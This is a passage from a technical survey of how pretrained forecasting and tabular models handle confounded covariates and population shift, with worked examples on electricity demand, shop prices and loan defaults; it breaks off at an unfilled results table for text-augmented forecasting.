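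Until the cause is clear, the engineer can make one forecast with the doubtful readings and one without them. For the evening peak, these might be 5,000 and 5,400 MW, and a grid operator can plan for both. Waiting does not always reveal the cause, because a meter stuck at a low value produces the same run of low evenings as a closed factory. The engineer can tell them apart only by checking a second meter or calling the factory.

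## Supplying covariates without importing spurious correlations

A longer history and retrieved cases describe only the past. A covariate can also provide information about the forecast period, such as the prices a shop has already chosen for next week. But the relation the model infers from the context may not hold in that period.

### How a model uses a covariate's future values

Suppose a shop supplies two years of daily sales and prices, along with next week's prices. Four pretrained models that accept such input handle it differently:

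- Chronos-2 processes the two series together, and its attention mechanism passes information between them. It also accepts covariates whose future is unknown.
- TiRex-2 accepts the same inputs but uses a recurrent network, which reads a series step by step.
- TabPFN-TS, a forecasting version of TabPFN, turns each day into a table row with the price as a column. It drops covariates without future values, because the rows to be predicted would have nothing in that column.
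- TimesFM-2.5 forecasts one series at a time. An add-on called XReg fits a linear regression of sales on the same day's price, and the model forecasts whatever the regression leaves unexplained.

The developers trained all four models to predict what came next in observed or simulated series, not what would happen if someone changed an input. The gap between a model's forecasts under two price plans therefore may not be the effect of the price.

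### Price, demand and season

A model can attribute the effect of the season to a discount, just as it attributed the effect of mild weather to the holiday indicator in the earlier example. Suppose a shop discounts ice cream in most summer weeks and few winter ones. A model that learns only from sales and prices may attribute all the extra summer sales to the discount. Its forecast for next July is still good if the shop plans the usual discount, but its forecast for a discounted week in January is too high.

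The season is a confounder, a factor that affects both the covariate and the target. The shop knows the calendar in advance, so it can supply the season as another covariate. The few discounted winter weeks then help separate the effect of the season from that of the discount. Some confounders go unrecorded, such as a street festival the manager heard about before setting the price.

Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, show how such a hidden factor distorts the estimated effect of price. Let q be sales, p the price and ξ the demand that the manager anticipates but the data omit:

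log q = β log p + ξ + ε

log p = −δξ + ν

Here β is the true effect of price, δ is how strongly the manager cuts prices when demand looks high, and ε and ν are other influences. A model fitted to these data learns the slope

β − δ Var(ξ) / Var(log p)

Suppose β = −2, so a 1% price increase lowers sales by about 2%. With δ = 0.5, Var(ξ) = 0.04 and Var(ν) = 0.01, the variance of log p is 0.5² × 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.02. The learned slope is then −2 − 0.02/0.02 = −3.

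As long as the manager keeps setting prices this way, −3 gives better forecasts than −2, because a high price is also a sign of weak demand. But if the shop raises prices because of a new tax, sales fall by 2% for each 1% increase, while the model predicts a 3% fall. The same error occurs in ordinary forecasts, without any what-if question, if the manager retires and a successor ignores anticipated demand when setting prices. Customers respond to prices as they always did, but the relation between price and sales in the data has changed, and a context from the old manager's years still implies −3.

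More data from those years would only make the estimate of −3 more precise. Hong and colleagues simulated sales of 40 facial-tissue products in 731 stores, so they knew the true effect of each price. Giving tabular models more rows generally reduced errors in both the sales forecasts and the estimated price effects when prices did not depend on hidden demand. When they did, more rows still generally improved the forecasts, but errors in the estimated price effects stayed the same or grew.

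On real sales of snack crackers, Chronos-2 had the lowest forecast error, 36.8%, but predicted lower sales after a 10% price increase in only 83% of cases. An econometric method designed to estimate effects had a forecast error of 46.3% and predicted lower sales in every case. This comparison covers only the direction of the effect, because nobody knows its true size in the real data.

### Measuring how much of a response is confounding

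*Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, the preregistered audit of October 2026, measures the problem in all four models. Its author, Zong-Han Bai, simulated series from three equations:

Z_t = 0.6 Z_{t−1} + noise

X_t = 0.5 X_{t−1} + α Z_{t−1} + noise

Y_t = 0.5 Y_{t−1} + β X_t + γ Z_{t−1} + noise

In the shop, Z would be underlying demand, X the size of the discount and Y sales. The parameter α sets how strongly the discount follows demand, and γ sets how strongly demand affects sales. The true immediate effect of the discount, β, is 1. The test has four steps:

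1. Give the model 512 steps of context in which the discount follows demand.
2. Make one forecast with the planned future discounts and another with all of them raised by the same amount. The change in the first forecast step, divided by that amount, is the model's response.
3. Repeat this with contexts in which α = 0, so the discount varies independently of demand, as in a randomised experiment.
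4. Subtract the average response in step 3 from the average response in step 2. The result is the confounding gap.

A model that has learned the true effect responds equally in both cases, so its gap is zero. A model that ignores the discount, such as TimesFM-2.5 without XReg, also has a gap of zero. Bai therefore also checks that the response after randomised contexts is close to 1.

The audit repeats the test with the model given one of three levels of information about the confounder Z: none, past values only, or both past and future values.

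### Why the confounder's past may not be enough

Having the confounder's past values seems as if it should solve the problem. A least-squares regression of Y_t on Y_{t−1}, X_t and Z_{t−1} recovers the correct β and γ. To forecast, however, the regression also needs future values of Z. In Bai's reference calculation, it estimates them from the planned values of X, using the slope

g = Cov(Z_{t−1}, X_t) / Var(X_t)

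Raising X by 1 then has two effects on the forecast. It adds β directly, and it raises the estimate of Z by g, which adds γg. The total response is

β + γg

Let β = α = γ = 1, and let every noise term have a variance of 1. With the persistence of 0.6 for Z and 0.5 for X given above:

- Var(Z) = 1 / (1 − 0.6²) = 1.56
- Cov(Z_{t−1}, X_t) = 1.56 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 2.23
- Var(X) = (1.56 + 1 + 0.6 × 2.23) / (1 − 0.5²) = 5.20

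So g = 2.23/5.20 = 0.43, and the forecast rises by 1.43 instead of 1. The calculation treats a discount that the shop is only considering as evidence that demand will be high. After a randomised context, g is zero and the response is 1, so the confounding gap is 0.43.

A better reference calculation is possible. The first forecast step depends on the last recorded value of Z, which the model already has, so a regression that used that value would respond by exactly 1 at that step. Only later steps depend on unknown values of Z. Bai acknowledges that estimating Z from X is a modelling choice.

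### What the audit found

The table compares each model's gap with that of the reference regression. A value of 1 means the model is as confounded as the regression. The last column shows how much of the gap remained after the model also received the confounder's future values. Giving the regression these values reduces its gap to zero.

| Model | Confounder hidden | Only its past supplied | Gap remaining with its future |
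|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.64 | 1.78 | 58% |
| TiRex-2 | 1.34 | 1.56 | 107% |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.00 | not applicable | 89% |
| TimesFM-2.5 with XReg | 1.26 | 1.62 | 88% |

Bai varied α and γ, and each model's gap rose almost in proportion to the regression's. The linear fit had an R² between 0.90 and 1.00 with the confounder hidden, and between 0.83 and 0.96 with its past supplied. TabPFN-TS matched the regression, but the other three models' immediate responses were about 1.3 to 1.8 times as confounded.

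The excess probably comes from timing. When a simpler regression leaves out yesterday's sales, its estimate of the effect of today's discount also includes influences that built up over many days. The three models' gaps are close to those of this simpler regression, and XReg is such a regression by design.

Supplying the confounder's past values made almost no difference. Chronos-2's average gap was 0.77 without them and 0.73 with them, and TiRex-2's was 0.62 in both cases. Supplying its future values helped Chronos-2, but TiRex-2's response to the discount after randomised contexts fell from 0.97 to 0.63, so adding one strong covariate weakened the model's use of another.

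Lengthening the context from 512 to 2,048 steps reduced Chronos-2's gap only from 0.98 to 0.85 in the more strongly confounded settings when only the confounder's past was supplied.

When the confounder is hidden, no method can recover X's effect on Y from their association alone, so the models' errors are unavoidable. To test whether the models use the confounder when they have it, Bai built pairs of systems in which X and Y had the same joint distribution but X had different effects on Y. Given the confounder's future values, least squares recovered the whole difference between the two effects, Chronos-2 recovered 75%, and TiRex-2 recovered 34%.

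Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 encode much of the information they would need for a better answer, even though they don't use it. Bai trained linear probes, which are simple regressions or classifiers, on the models' internal representations. The probes were 96% and 94% accurate at detecting whether a context was randomised, and they estimated the true effect with an R² between 0.71 and 0.90. Their estimates of the size of the bias were much worse, with an R² near 0 for Chronos-2 and 0.15 for TiRex-2, so the results don't show that the models encode the correction itself.

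The audit also used an outside benchmark, *DoTime* (Thumm, Anthony and Chen, 2026), which provides simulated systems with known responses to interventions, arranged in eight causal structures. Chronos-2 correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 68% of cases, compared with 77% for a plain regression that did not adjust for confounders. It was better than the regression at predicting the level of the outcome.

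Tests on two physical systems gave a different result, with weak responses as the main fault. In a small wind tunnel, X was the load on the intake fan, Z the load on the exhaust fan and Y the air pressure. Both loads followed random paths, so the true effect can be estimated from the full dataset, but within a short window the two paths often drift together by chance. Chronos-2's response was 33% to 47% of the true effect and TiRex-2's was 18% to 22%, and neither varied much with the chance correlation. In a second device, which measures coloured light, Chronos-2's response was 56% to 84% of the true effect. The evidence for confounded responses comes mostly from simulations.

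The audit is a single-author preprint. Bai plans to publish the preregistration file and the code with the final version, so readers can't yet check the results against the original plan. The rules fixed in advance also didn't anticipate gaps as large as those of Chronos-2, so the audit reports them as unclassified. Nobody appears to have published a reply or replication as of November 2026, but Hong and colleagues support the audit's main conclusion with different simulations and partly different models. Neither study tested TimesFM-3, which takes covariates directly instead of through XReg.

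### Responses that are too weak

In *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*, Won (2026) found weak responses in simulated machines too. The inputs varied independently of everything else, so there was no confounding. Chronos-2 predicted changes in the right direction but at only 33% to 80% of their true size.

TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS did worse because their standard covariate inputs relate each output only to the input at the same moment, while a machine keeps responding after its input has changed. Their errors were about as large as if they had predicted no change. When Won gave TimesFM-2.5 another 32 columns of earlier input values, its response grew to between 81% and 108% of the true size, but the timing and shape were still poor.

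Electricity demand also depends on earlier temperatures, because buildings stay warm after a hot day. An engineer using either model should therefore test columns for the temperature a few hours earlier and a day earlier. Starting with a handful of these columns is better than starting with 32, because Won's regression performed poorly with many overlapping columns.

The weak responses are compatible with the confounded ones in the audit. Chronos-2's average response there was also below the true value after randomised contexts, at 0.81 to 0.97. The two errors can cancel out. In the worked example, a model that reproduces only 70% of the confounded response of 1.43 gives the correct response of 1.00 by accident. The errors stop cancelling when either the strength of the confounding or the degree to which the model under-responds changes.

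Won also found that adding random noise to the past outputs and averaging four forecasts helps without retraining the model. On a simple oscillator, this reduced Chronos-2's error in the predicted change from 0.67 to 0.36, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. The method does little against confounding. In Bai's test, it reduced the gap by 6% when only the confounder's past was supplied and by 34% when its future was supplied too.

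### Repair by further training

Bai's main remedy is interventional post-training, or further training of the finished model on data where the covariate was randomised. In such data, the covariate's association with the target is much closer to its effect on the target, so the usual forecasting objective teaches the model to respond to the effect. This training changes the model's parameters, although users can freeze them again afterwards.

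Bai trained Chronos-2 on 3,000 simulated series, which took five to eight minutes on a laptop's graphics processor. The gap shrank by 78% when the model was given only the confounder's past, and by 82% when it was also given the confounder's future. But the average error on 200 ordinary hourly series rose by 47%, partly because the model lost some of what it had learned in its original training. Won's 26-minute training on simulated machines also raised the median error on hourly series, from 0.69 to 0.89.

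Mixing in artificial series like those used to pretrain the Chronos family reduced the average increase in forecasting error from 47% to 10%. Bai then trained only a small set of added parameters (low-rank adaptation) and increased the number of artificial series to 4,500. Over three runs, this version reduced the gap by 52% with the confounder's past values and by 61% with its future values, while forecasting error rose by 1.4% on average and 2.9% at the median.

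Past values narrow the gap between the responses after confounded and randomised contexts, but only about half of that reduction reflects less confounding. In the main run, the response after confounded contexts fell from 1.72 to 1.46, and the response after randomised contexts rose from 0.75 to 1.01. Each change narrowed the gap by 0.26, but the rise corrected a weak response. The repaired model is still about as confounded as an ordinary least squares regression, which gives 1.42 after the same confounded contexts.

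The repair also didn't carry over well to physical equipment. In the wind tunnel, the response was still only 42% to 56% of the true effect, and in the light device it was 15% to 52% too large. Bai set the criteria for success in advance but tried about 20 versions of the training, so the figures for the chosen version may be somewhat optimistic.

A developer could instead train a model on interventions from the start. *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models* (2026) describes a generator that produces training data by simulating each system with and without an intervention. Thumm and colleagues trained two models of equal size, one on interventions and one on ordinary observations. The model trained on interventions predicted the direction of effects better in every causal structure, series length and training run they tested.

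### Deciding which covariates to admit

The criterion for including a covariate depends on whether someone will set it in a new way. Nobody sets the temperature, so an engineer forecasting electricity demand can include it if it improves forecasts on recent dates. That test should use the weather forecasts available at the time, because measured temperatures would make temperature look more useful than it will be in practice.

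For a price or tariff, the engineer should first ask what led people to change it in the past. The context should include the past and future values of any confounder, meaning a cause of those changes that also affects demand, such as the season or a public holiday. If the future values are unknown, the engineer can forecast them separately and supply the same forecast with every price plan. In a least-squares regression, this stops a planned price from changing the estimate of the confounder, even if the forecast is wrong. The audit suggests Chronos-2 would still have part of the bias.

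Some covariates improve the sales forecast but make the predicted price effect less accurate. These include consequences of the price, such as the number of customers who visit the shop. If a price increase keeps customers away, holding visits fixed hides part of its effect on sales.

Another kind is an instrument, such as the wholesale cost, which changes the price but affects sales only through the price. In the earlier calculation, the variance of log p was 0.02. If cost explains 0.008 of that, the variance among weeks with the same cost is only 0.012, and a larger share of it comes from hidden demand. The learned slope worsens from −3 to −2 − 0.02/0.012 = −3.67.

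In simulations by Hong and colleagues, adding raw instruments lowered TabPFN's sales forecast error from 35.3% to 32.9% but raised its error in the price effect from 9.4% to 19.3%. Predicting no effect at all would have given an error of 14.4%. Supplying the part of the price that the instruments and the other inputs did not explain lowered the error in the price effect to 5.2%, because this column helps the model separate hidden demand from the effect of the price.

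Before using a plan, the engineer should check that its values lie within the range in the context. *CovNovBench* (Pan, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on covariate values or treatments that were absent from the history, and the error was higher than for familiar values in 52 of 54 comparisons. This happens even without confounding. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) varied the covariates independently in simulations of data centres, power grids, traffic and water networks, and compared a range of models with a forecast that repeats the last value. The models' error was 48% to 85% lower than that forecast's when a past event recurred, but ranged from 50% lower to 7% higher for values outside the past range. If a shop has never discounted by more than 20%, it therefore needs a real trial of a 40% discount.

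### Using a randomised stretch and a null covariate

The most reliable protection is a stretch of context in which the covariate varied at random. A shop could set each day's price at random within a narrow range for several months and give the model only those months. Adding those months to the older data may not be enough. When Bai placed two or eight randomised series beside a confounded context, the model's response to the confounded context did not improve.

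The stretch also has to be long. Chronos-2's response was 64% to 77% of the true effect after 128 steps of randomised context, and 84% to 96% after 512. With daily prices, 128 steps take more than four months. A shop with less data can estimate the price effect by regression on the randomised days and apply it to the model's forecast at the usual price. If that forecast is 1,000 tubs and a 1% price increase lowers sales by 2%, a 5% increase gives about 900 tubs. *ThermoForce*, a study of heating and cooling in buildings cited by Won, similarly combined a frozen forecaster with a separate model of the response.

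Without randomised data, the engineer can still test the model with a null covariate, an artificial series that has no effect on the target. To check whether a demand forecast credits other covariates with the effect of temperature:

1. Create a series that follows the previous day's temperature, plus random noise.
2. Supply its past and future values to the model, without the temperature itself.
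3. Raise its future values by one standard deviation and record how much the demand forecast changes.
4. Repeat the test with a series made only of noise.
5. Repeat step 3 with the real temperature supplied as well, leaving its future values unchanged.

The true effect of the artificial series is zero each time. If the forecast changes in step 3 but not in step 4, the model is attributing the effect of temperature to the artificial series. Step 5 shows how much of this error remains when the model is given the temperature. In the audit's version of the test, Chronos-2's estimated effect was 0.47 with only the confounder's past values, 0.16 with its future values, and zero after randomised contexts.

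A model that ignores all covariates would also pass this test. The engineer should therefore replace the real covariate's future values with values from another period and check whether the forecast error rises on recent dates. Won found almost no increase for TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS on three measured systems. If the error stays the same, the model gains nothing from that covariate in its current form, so the engineer can try adding its earlier values as columns or leave it out.

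## Supplying labelled rows to tabular models when the population changes

Like a covariate in forecasting, a column in a table can mislead a tabular model when the column's relation to the target changes. The borrowers or patients in the labelled rows may differ from those whose outcomes the model must predict.

### How the model reads a query against the rows

TabPFN and similar models are prior-fitted networks. Their developers choose a prior, which is a distribution over processes that could generate a table. They draw a process from it, generate a table, hide the labels of some rows and train the network to predict them from the other rows. After millions of such tables, the network can do the same for a real one. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TAFFY*, describe the steps for a recent model of this type:

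1. The network encodes each row as a list of numbers, which includes the label if the row has one.
2. Attention passes information between the labelled rows.
3. Each query row takes in information from the labelled rows, but not from the other queries.
4. The network outputs a probability for each class.

The labelled rows and the queries in a training table normally come from the same process. Patterns in the labelled rows therefore also hold in the queries, apart from chance differences, and training rewards the network for relying on them.

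Suppose a lender wants to predict which borrowers will default within a year. One column shows whether the borrower is on a reduced payment plan. The lender used to offer the plan only to people who had already missed several payments, and most of them defaulted. It now offers the plan to everyone by letter. Careful borrowers sign up early, while many of those in trouble never reply. The figures are invented:

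| On the plan | Labelled loans | Defaulted | New loans | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 200 | 180 (90%) | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| No | 800 | 40 (5%) | 800 | 200 (25%) |

A model that has learned the old pattern gives each new borrower on the plan a 90% chance of default, but 95% of them repay. Across all borrowers, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) is 0.336. A model without the column would predict 22% for everyone and have an error of 0.166.

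Among the old loans, the column lowers the error from 0.172 to 0.056, so it looks excellent if the lender tests the model on a random sample of those loans.

### How much accuracy the models lose

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine pretrained models, including TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, a competing model. They used three datasets from TableShift, a benchmark that separates the test rows by population:

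| Dataset | Outcome to predict | What changes | Labelled rows | Test rows, same population | Test rows, new population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Repayment of a home-equity credit line | Share of borrowers who repay (label shift) | 2,220 | 278 | 6,914 |
| Childhood Lead | High blood lead in a child | Household poverty | 11,807 | 1,476 | 11,466 |
| Voting | Turnout in US elections | Region, with the South held out | 37,548 | 4,694 | 23,103 |

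The models used their default settings, with no further training. They were scored by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (random guessing scores 0.5). Loza and colleagues report that scores fell by 0.003 to 0.060 in the new population. The drops were largest on Childhood Lead and smallest on Voting, where most models scored 0.88 to 0.90 in the original population.

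These losses are modest, but ROC-AUC doesn't reflect every kind of failure. It depends only on the order of the predictions, so a model could double every borrower's predicted risk of default and keep the same score. For the same reason, a change in the share of borrowers who repay should not affect the score if nothing else changes. The loss on HELOC therefore comes either from some other difference between the populations or from chance. The original population has only 278 test rows, so its score has a standard error of at least 0.03, which is half the largest loss reported on any dataset.

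The study also can't show which type of shift is worst, because each type appears in only one dataset. It describes the poverty shift as the most damaging in one place and label shift as the most relevant in another. Its comparison of pretraining data is also unreliable, because it classes the TabPFN models as pretrained on real data, whereas *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists TabPFN v2, 2.5 and 3 as trained on synthetic tables.

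### Whether tree-based models hold up better

Loza and colleagues didn't test decision-tree ensembles such as XGBoost and CatBoost, which were the standard choice for tables before models like TabPFN. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, did compare them, on nine datasets from TableShift and a similar benchmark. The table shows each model's average rank over four measures of accuracy, where 1 is best:

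| Model | Without a shift | With a shift |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| XGBoost | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| TabPFN v2 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| RealMLP, a neural network | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| Random forest | 4.75 | 5.00 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that tree models remain the best general choice when the data shift. But TabPFN v2 ranked almost as low without a shift, so most of its disadvantage has another cause. Dataset size may have contributed, since the datasets had up to 50,000 rows and TabPFN v2 was built for 10,000. Tuning may have too, since the tree models had their settings tuned for each dataset.

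XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both covariate shift and concept shift, and its lead was larger under concept shift. The payment plan is a case of concept shift.

*Beyond IID* (2026) tests newer versions more broadly, comparing pretrained models with tuned tree ensembles and neural networks on 142 datasets. Some tests predict later rows from earlier ones, and others hold out whole groups, such as a hospital or country absent from the labelled rows. The tuned conventional models did better overall on both kinds of test. In the tests over time, this was mainly due to dataset size, as 57% of those datasets had more than 100,000 labelled rows. An analysis that included TabPFN-3 and adjusted for size found no significant disadvantage for pretrained models on later rows, but found a significant one on unseen groups.

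A lender with 20,000 past loans therefore has no strong reason to avoid a pretrained model for next year's applicants, but it has more reason for caution when opening in a new country. *Beyond IID* ranks the models but doesn't measure how much accuracy each one loses to the shift. Several of its researchers also develop TabPFN or TabICLv2. Neither *Beyond IID* nor the study by Loza and colleagues covers TabPFN-3.5, which Prior Labs described in September 2026. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests ways to detect harmful shift at prediction time for TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2.

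### Pretraining on processes that change over time

If a network relies on old patterns because they always held in its training tables, developers can train it on tables where the patterns change. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) did this with the first version of TabPFN in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*.

In the original prior, a random network of causes and effects generates each table. Each variable v is a function h of a weighted sum of its causes u, plus noise ε:

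v = h(Σ w u + ε)

Some variables become the table's columns and one becomes the label. The weights w are the same for every row, except in the drift-resilient prior, where a few of them depend on the period c in which the row arises, such as the month. A second random network takes c as input and outputs the changes in those weights. Because one network produces all the changes, they tend to be related, as when a recession affects both incomes and house prices.

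Changing weights can alter the mix of inputs, the share of each label or the relation between inputs and label, depending on where the weights are. In the loan example, the weight linking the payment plan to default would shrink over several months and then change sign.

The user gives every row, including the queries, a period number. The model converts this number into one value that changes linearly with time and several that follow sine waves. The linear value can continue past the last labelled period, and the sine waves can represent seasons. Helli and colleagues found that this encoding helped slightly, if at all, and that the gains came from the training tables.

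They tested the model on 8 artificial and 10 real datasets, always predicting periods later than the labelled ones. The comparison is with the best result from any other method, which included the original TabPFN and tuned tree ensembles:

| Measure | Artificial, best other | Artificial, drift-resilient | Real, best other | Real, drift-resilient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.665 | 0.754 | 0.712 | 0.736 |
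| ROC-AUC | 0.749 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Calibration error | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so lower is better. The gains on artificial data are large, but the network had trained on some shifts generated by similar causal models. On real data, the ROC-AUC barely changed. The lower calibration error may be more useful to a lender, because it means fewer confident mistakes.

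On one artificial dataset, the model had labels for periods 0 to 3 and had to predict periods 4 to 6. It moved the boundary between the classes in the direction of the earlier changes and became less certain with each period, whereas the original TabPFN mostly kept the old boundary. Extending the trend only works if the change has already begun in the labelled rows. If the lender changed its payment plan after the last labelled loan, those rows show no trend that the model could extend.

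*Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test on nine data streams, in which rows arrive one at a time and the model predicts each label before receiving it. The drift-resilient model averaged 83.8% accuracy and the original TabPFN 80.5%. TabICLv2 averaged about 86% without any training on drift, so switching to a better general model can improve accuracy more than training an older one on drift. A drift-resilient version of a current model might combine both advantages, but none of these studies tests one.

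Half of TAFFY's training tables mix rows from up to four related processes, without identifying which process produced each row. Li and colleagues report that TAFFY has the best average rank on 11 collections of benchmark datasets. But the queries in each training table come from the same mixture as the labelled rows, so this training does not prepare the model for a population missing from the context.

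### Pretraining on columns that reverse

*Shaping the Prior* trains a network directly on the failure in the loan table. For some columns, the generator replaces the values in the labelled rows with

x = λy + ε

where y is the standardised label and λ sets how strongly the column reveals it. In the query rows, it uses

x = sρλy + ε

The factor ρ, between 0 and 1, weakens the association, and the sign s, either 1 or −1, reverses it when negative. With λ = 2, ρ = 0.5 and s = −1, a label one standard deviation above the mean gives x = 2 in a labelled row and x = −1 in a query, ignoring noise. The generator can also rescale or shift other columns in the queries only, add a hidden common cause of columns and label, or change the process at a random point in the table.

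This training can't show the network which column will reverse in a new table, so it can only make predictions more cautious in general. Suppose one in five columns as predictive as the payment plan reverses during training, and that a reversal would cut the default rate among borrowers on the plan to 5%. The best prediction for a borrower on the plan is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 5% = 73%, instead of 90%. This makes the error smaller if the column reverses, but it also makes the prediction worse if the column doesn't.

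The experiments trained the same small network on 40,000 tables from each version of the generator. The basic version uses one type of process per table and the hybrid version combines several. The scores are average ROC-AUC on two collections of real datasets:

| Training tables | TabArena | OpenML-CC18 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| Basic, with shifts | 0.801 | 0.781 |
| Basic and hybrid | 0.832 | 0.831 |
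| Basic and hybrid, with shifts | 0.819 | 0.806 |
| Everything, with gradually increasing difficulty | 0.819 | 0.825 |

Adding shifts helped when the training tables were simple, probably because it made them more varied, but it lowered both scores when the tables were already varied. *Shaping the Prior* claims that the shifts contribute independently of the other parts, but these results suggest that their benefit depends on those parts. The paper also acknowledges that standard benchmarks don't fully capture the shifted conditions that the shifts are meant to prepare the model for, so we still don't know whether this training reduces errors like those in the loan table.

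### Recent rows, nearby rows or all rows

Users who can't retrain a model can still choose its labelled rows. Leaving out old rows removes outdated patterns but also reduces the sample, as with the length of a forecasting window. Helli and colleagues compared the options for several ordinary models. The table shows F1 on later periods, a score between 0 and 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms:

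| Model | Datasets | All rows | All rows, with a period column | Last period only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original TabPFN | Artificial | 0.467 | 0.567 | 0.574 |
| CatBoost | Artificial | 0.476 | 0.588 | 0.564 |
| Original TabPFN | Real | 0.668 | 0.661 | 0.637 |
| CatBoost | Real | 0.642 | 0.646 | 0.627 |

On the artificial datasets, where the shifts were stronger on average, using only the last period worked much better than using all rows without dates. Keeping all rows and adding a period column worked about as well. On the real datasets, discarding the older rows hurt performance more than keeping their outdated patterns did. Adding a period column to the full data is therefore a sensible first choice if the model can handle that many rows.

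In a continuous stream, the context eventually fills up and some rows must be dropped. Verma and colleagues found that dropping the oldest row was as accurate as two more elaborate methods of choosing which rows to keep. The number of rows kept mattered more. On a stream of daily weather records, TabICLv2's accuracy rose from 78.8% with 100 rows to 81.8% with 1,000. On an artificial stream of loan applicants, where the rule that determines the label changed abruptly three times, its accuracy peaked at 93.8% with 500 rows and fell slightly to 93.5% with 1,000.

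Those tests assume that each label arrives immediately. A lender learns only after a year whether a borrower defaulted within a year, so even its newest labelled loans are a year old. When Verma and colleagues delayed the labels, all the methods became less accurate. On one stream of smart-meter data, choosing which older rows to keep then worked better than keeping the latest ones, but not on the other streams.

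Another option is to select the labelled rows most similar to each query. This can help under covariate shift, because more of the context then comes from the kinds of borrower that have become common. Under concept shift it can make predictions worse, because the rows most similar to a new borrower on the payment plan are the 200 old borrowers on the plan, 90% of whom defaulted.

Both kinds of selection can remove rare groups. Suppose a lender has 10,000 past loans, 100 of them to farmers, who default 10% of the time. The full table contains about 10 defaults by farmers. The latest 2,000 loans contain about 20 farmers, and there is a 12% chance that none of them defaulted. The model could then predict that farmers are safe borrowers. Overall accuracy would hardly change, since the error affects only one loan in a hundred.

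DualFIFO, one of the elaborate methods in the stream tests, reserves part of its memory for a balanced set of older rows from every class. Its overall accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 80.5% for keeping the latest rows with the same model. When every class counted equally, DualFIFO scored 77.0% and keeping the latest rows scored 76.2%. This small gain suggests why a lender should keep all its records of loans to farmers even if it drops other old loan records.

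### Choosing the rows and columns for the loan model

The lender can compare these options on past loans, using only the labels known at the time. It should test all rows, all rows with a period column, and recent rows plus all rows from rare groups. It should score each option on each group and overall. For a new branch or country, it should instead hold out one existing branch or country at a time.

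No such test can reveal a change that came after the last known outcome. The lender knows it changed the payment plan, so it should remove that column from both the labelled rows and the queries until new outcomes arrive. Removing it only from the queries is riskier, because the lender must then fill in a made-up value. When Cheng and colleagues removed a fifth of the columns from the queries alone and filled them in, TabPFN v2's accuracy on two-class problems fell from 85.2% to 80.9%.

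Once outcomes under the new plan arrive, the lender has to separate them from the old ones. Adding 100 borrowers on the new plan, 5 of whom defaulted, to the 200 on the old one still gives a combined default rate of 62%. A marker column, like the one for the factory closure, lets the model distinguish the two versions of the plan.

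## Adding text and announced events when past data hold no precedent

The lender knew that its payment plan had changed before any loan outcome could show it. An engineer forecasting electricity demand can also know about a change before it appears in the data. Suppose the factory will close in two weeks. Every stored week includes the factory, so a search returns weeks with evening peaks near 5,400 MW, not the 5,000 MW that will follow the closure.

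Xie and colleagues point out that retrieval helps least after a change of regime, because the store is unlikely to hold a close match yet. A streaming store shortens the wait for a match but doesn't remove it. If each case is a one-week window plus a one-day continuation, the first case recorded entirely after the closure is complete eight days later. A marker column doesn't help at first either, because it would be 0 throughout the history and the model would have no example of what a 1 means.

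A notice that the factory will close on 1 April, together with the factory's usual evening load, gives the date and size of the change.

### How text reaches a numerical forecast

Most pretrained forecasters accept only numbers, so a language model usually has to read the text. Methods differ in how much control they give it:

- In direct prompting, the language model receives the history as a list of numbers, along with the text, and writes the forecast itself.
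- CoCo, the method in *TSFM Meets LLM* (2026), turns the text into covariates for a pretrained forecaster.
- In *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026), a pretrained forecaster produces several continuations at each step, and the language model only ranks them and judges the completed forecasts against the text.
- MoiraiAgent, from Salesforce, starts with the forecast of a pretrained model, and a language model then edits it with code.

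Direct prompting relies on language models to forecast, which they do badly. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two language models from mid-2026 forecast from past data alone. Compared with repeating the last season, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 5% lower error and Claude Opus 4.8 an 11% higher one, while four pretrained forecasters had errors 20% to 22% lower. *Beyond Numerical Time Series* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that general-purpose language models forecast poorly, and that letting them refine a forecast did not help consistently.

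Ranking is safer, but the language model can't choose a continuation with a 400 MW drop if none of them contains one.

### Finding the right documents

Tang, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Dr-CiK*, tested whether AI agents can find useful text and whether forecasts improve as a result. Their benchmark has 279 forecasting tasks and a shared collection of 10,342 generated documents. The relevant facts for a task are typically spread over 12 documents. Another 25 are distractors, five of each type below. The examples are invented:

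| Type of distractor | Example for the demand forecast |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant | A manual on how the grid operator files its meter readings |
| Wrong variable | A new tax that affects the price of electricity but not demand |
| Wrong entity | A factory closure in another region |
| Wrong period | A closure of the same factory ten years ago |
| False history | A report that evening peaks have been falling for months, when the series shows they haven't |

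An agent receives the history, the task and the unlabelled collection. It searches, reads, and writes a list of claims with the documents that support them. A separate forecaster then receives the history and the claims. Tang and colleagues separately evaluate the final forecast, the agent's research, and the forecaster's use of evidence whose quality they control.

The table gives the final errors on all 279 tasks, measured as CRPS divided by the average size of the outcomes. Aurora is a pretrained forecaster that accepts text directly.

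| Text supplied | Gemini, prompted directly | MoiraiAgent | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
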